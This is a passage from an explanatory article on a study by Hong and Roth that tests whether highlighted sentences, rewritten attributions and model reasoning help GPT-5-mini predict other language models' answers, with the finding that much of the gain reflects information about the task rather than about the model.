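| Rewritten attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Top-scored word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Quoting the sentence with the highest MExGen score helped more than the explanation a model wrote after answering, but less than the model's step-by-step reasoning. For Llama-3, a random sentence added only 4.5 points, so the choice of sentence evidently mattered.

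However, these gains may come more from information about the passage than from information about the model. GPT-5-mini's prompts included both questions and the model's first answer but not the passage. A quoted sentence therefore gave GPT-5-mini facts it otherwise lacked, and some of those facts could help it answer the second question. In one successful case, the model's reasoning showed that the passage did not mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine". GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would give no answer to a question about when that office was founded.

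The rewritten attributions support this reading. One quoted sentence described an invention of 1804 and the engine that Arthur Woolf patented in 1805, but the rewritten version kept only the patent, which was the answer to the first question. Dropping such details would matter a lot if GPT-5-mini was using the sentence as a source, but little if the explanation was useful because it showed what the model had relied on.

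Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama-3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama-3's own answers and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted those of the other two models, so about three quarters of the benefit seems to come from information about the task that would help predict any model's answers.

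The result also depends on the predictor. Adding the top-scored word to the quoted sentence lowered the gain for all three models, although it removed no information. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the top-scored sentence added only 3.9 points for Llama-3, while the step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

Hong and Roth leave open how closely such predictions match those of people. Their earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), included human participants, but it tested models' own explanations rather than attributions. Repeating the comparison with people who can read the passage in both conditions would show whether they learn anything about the model from a highlighted sentence that they do not learn from the passage alone.
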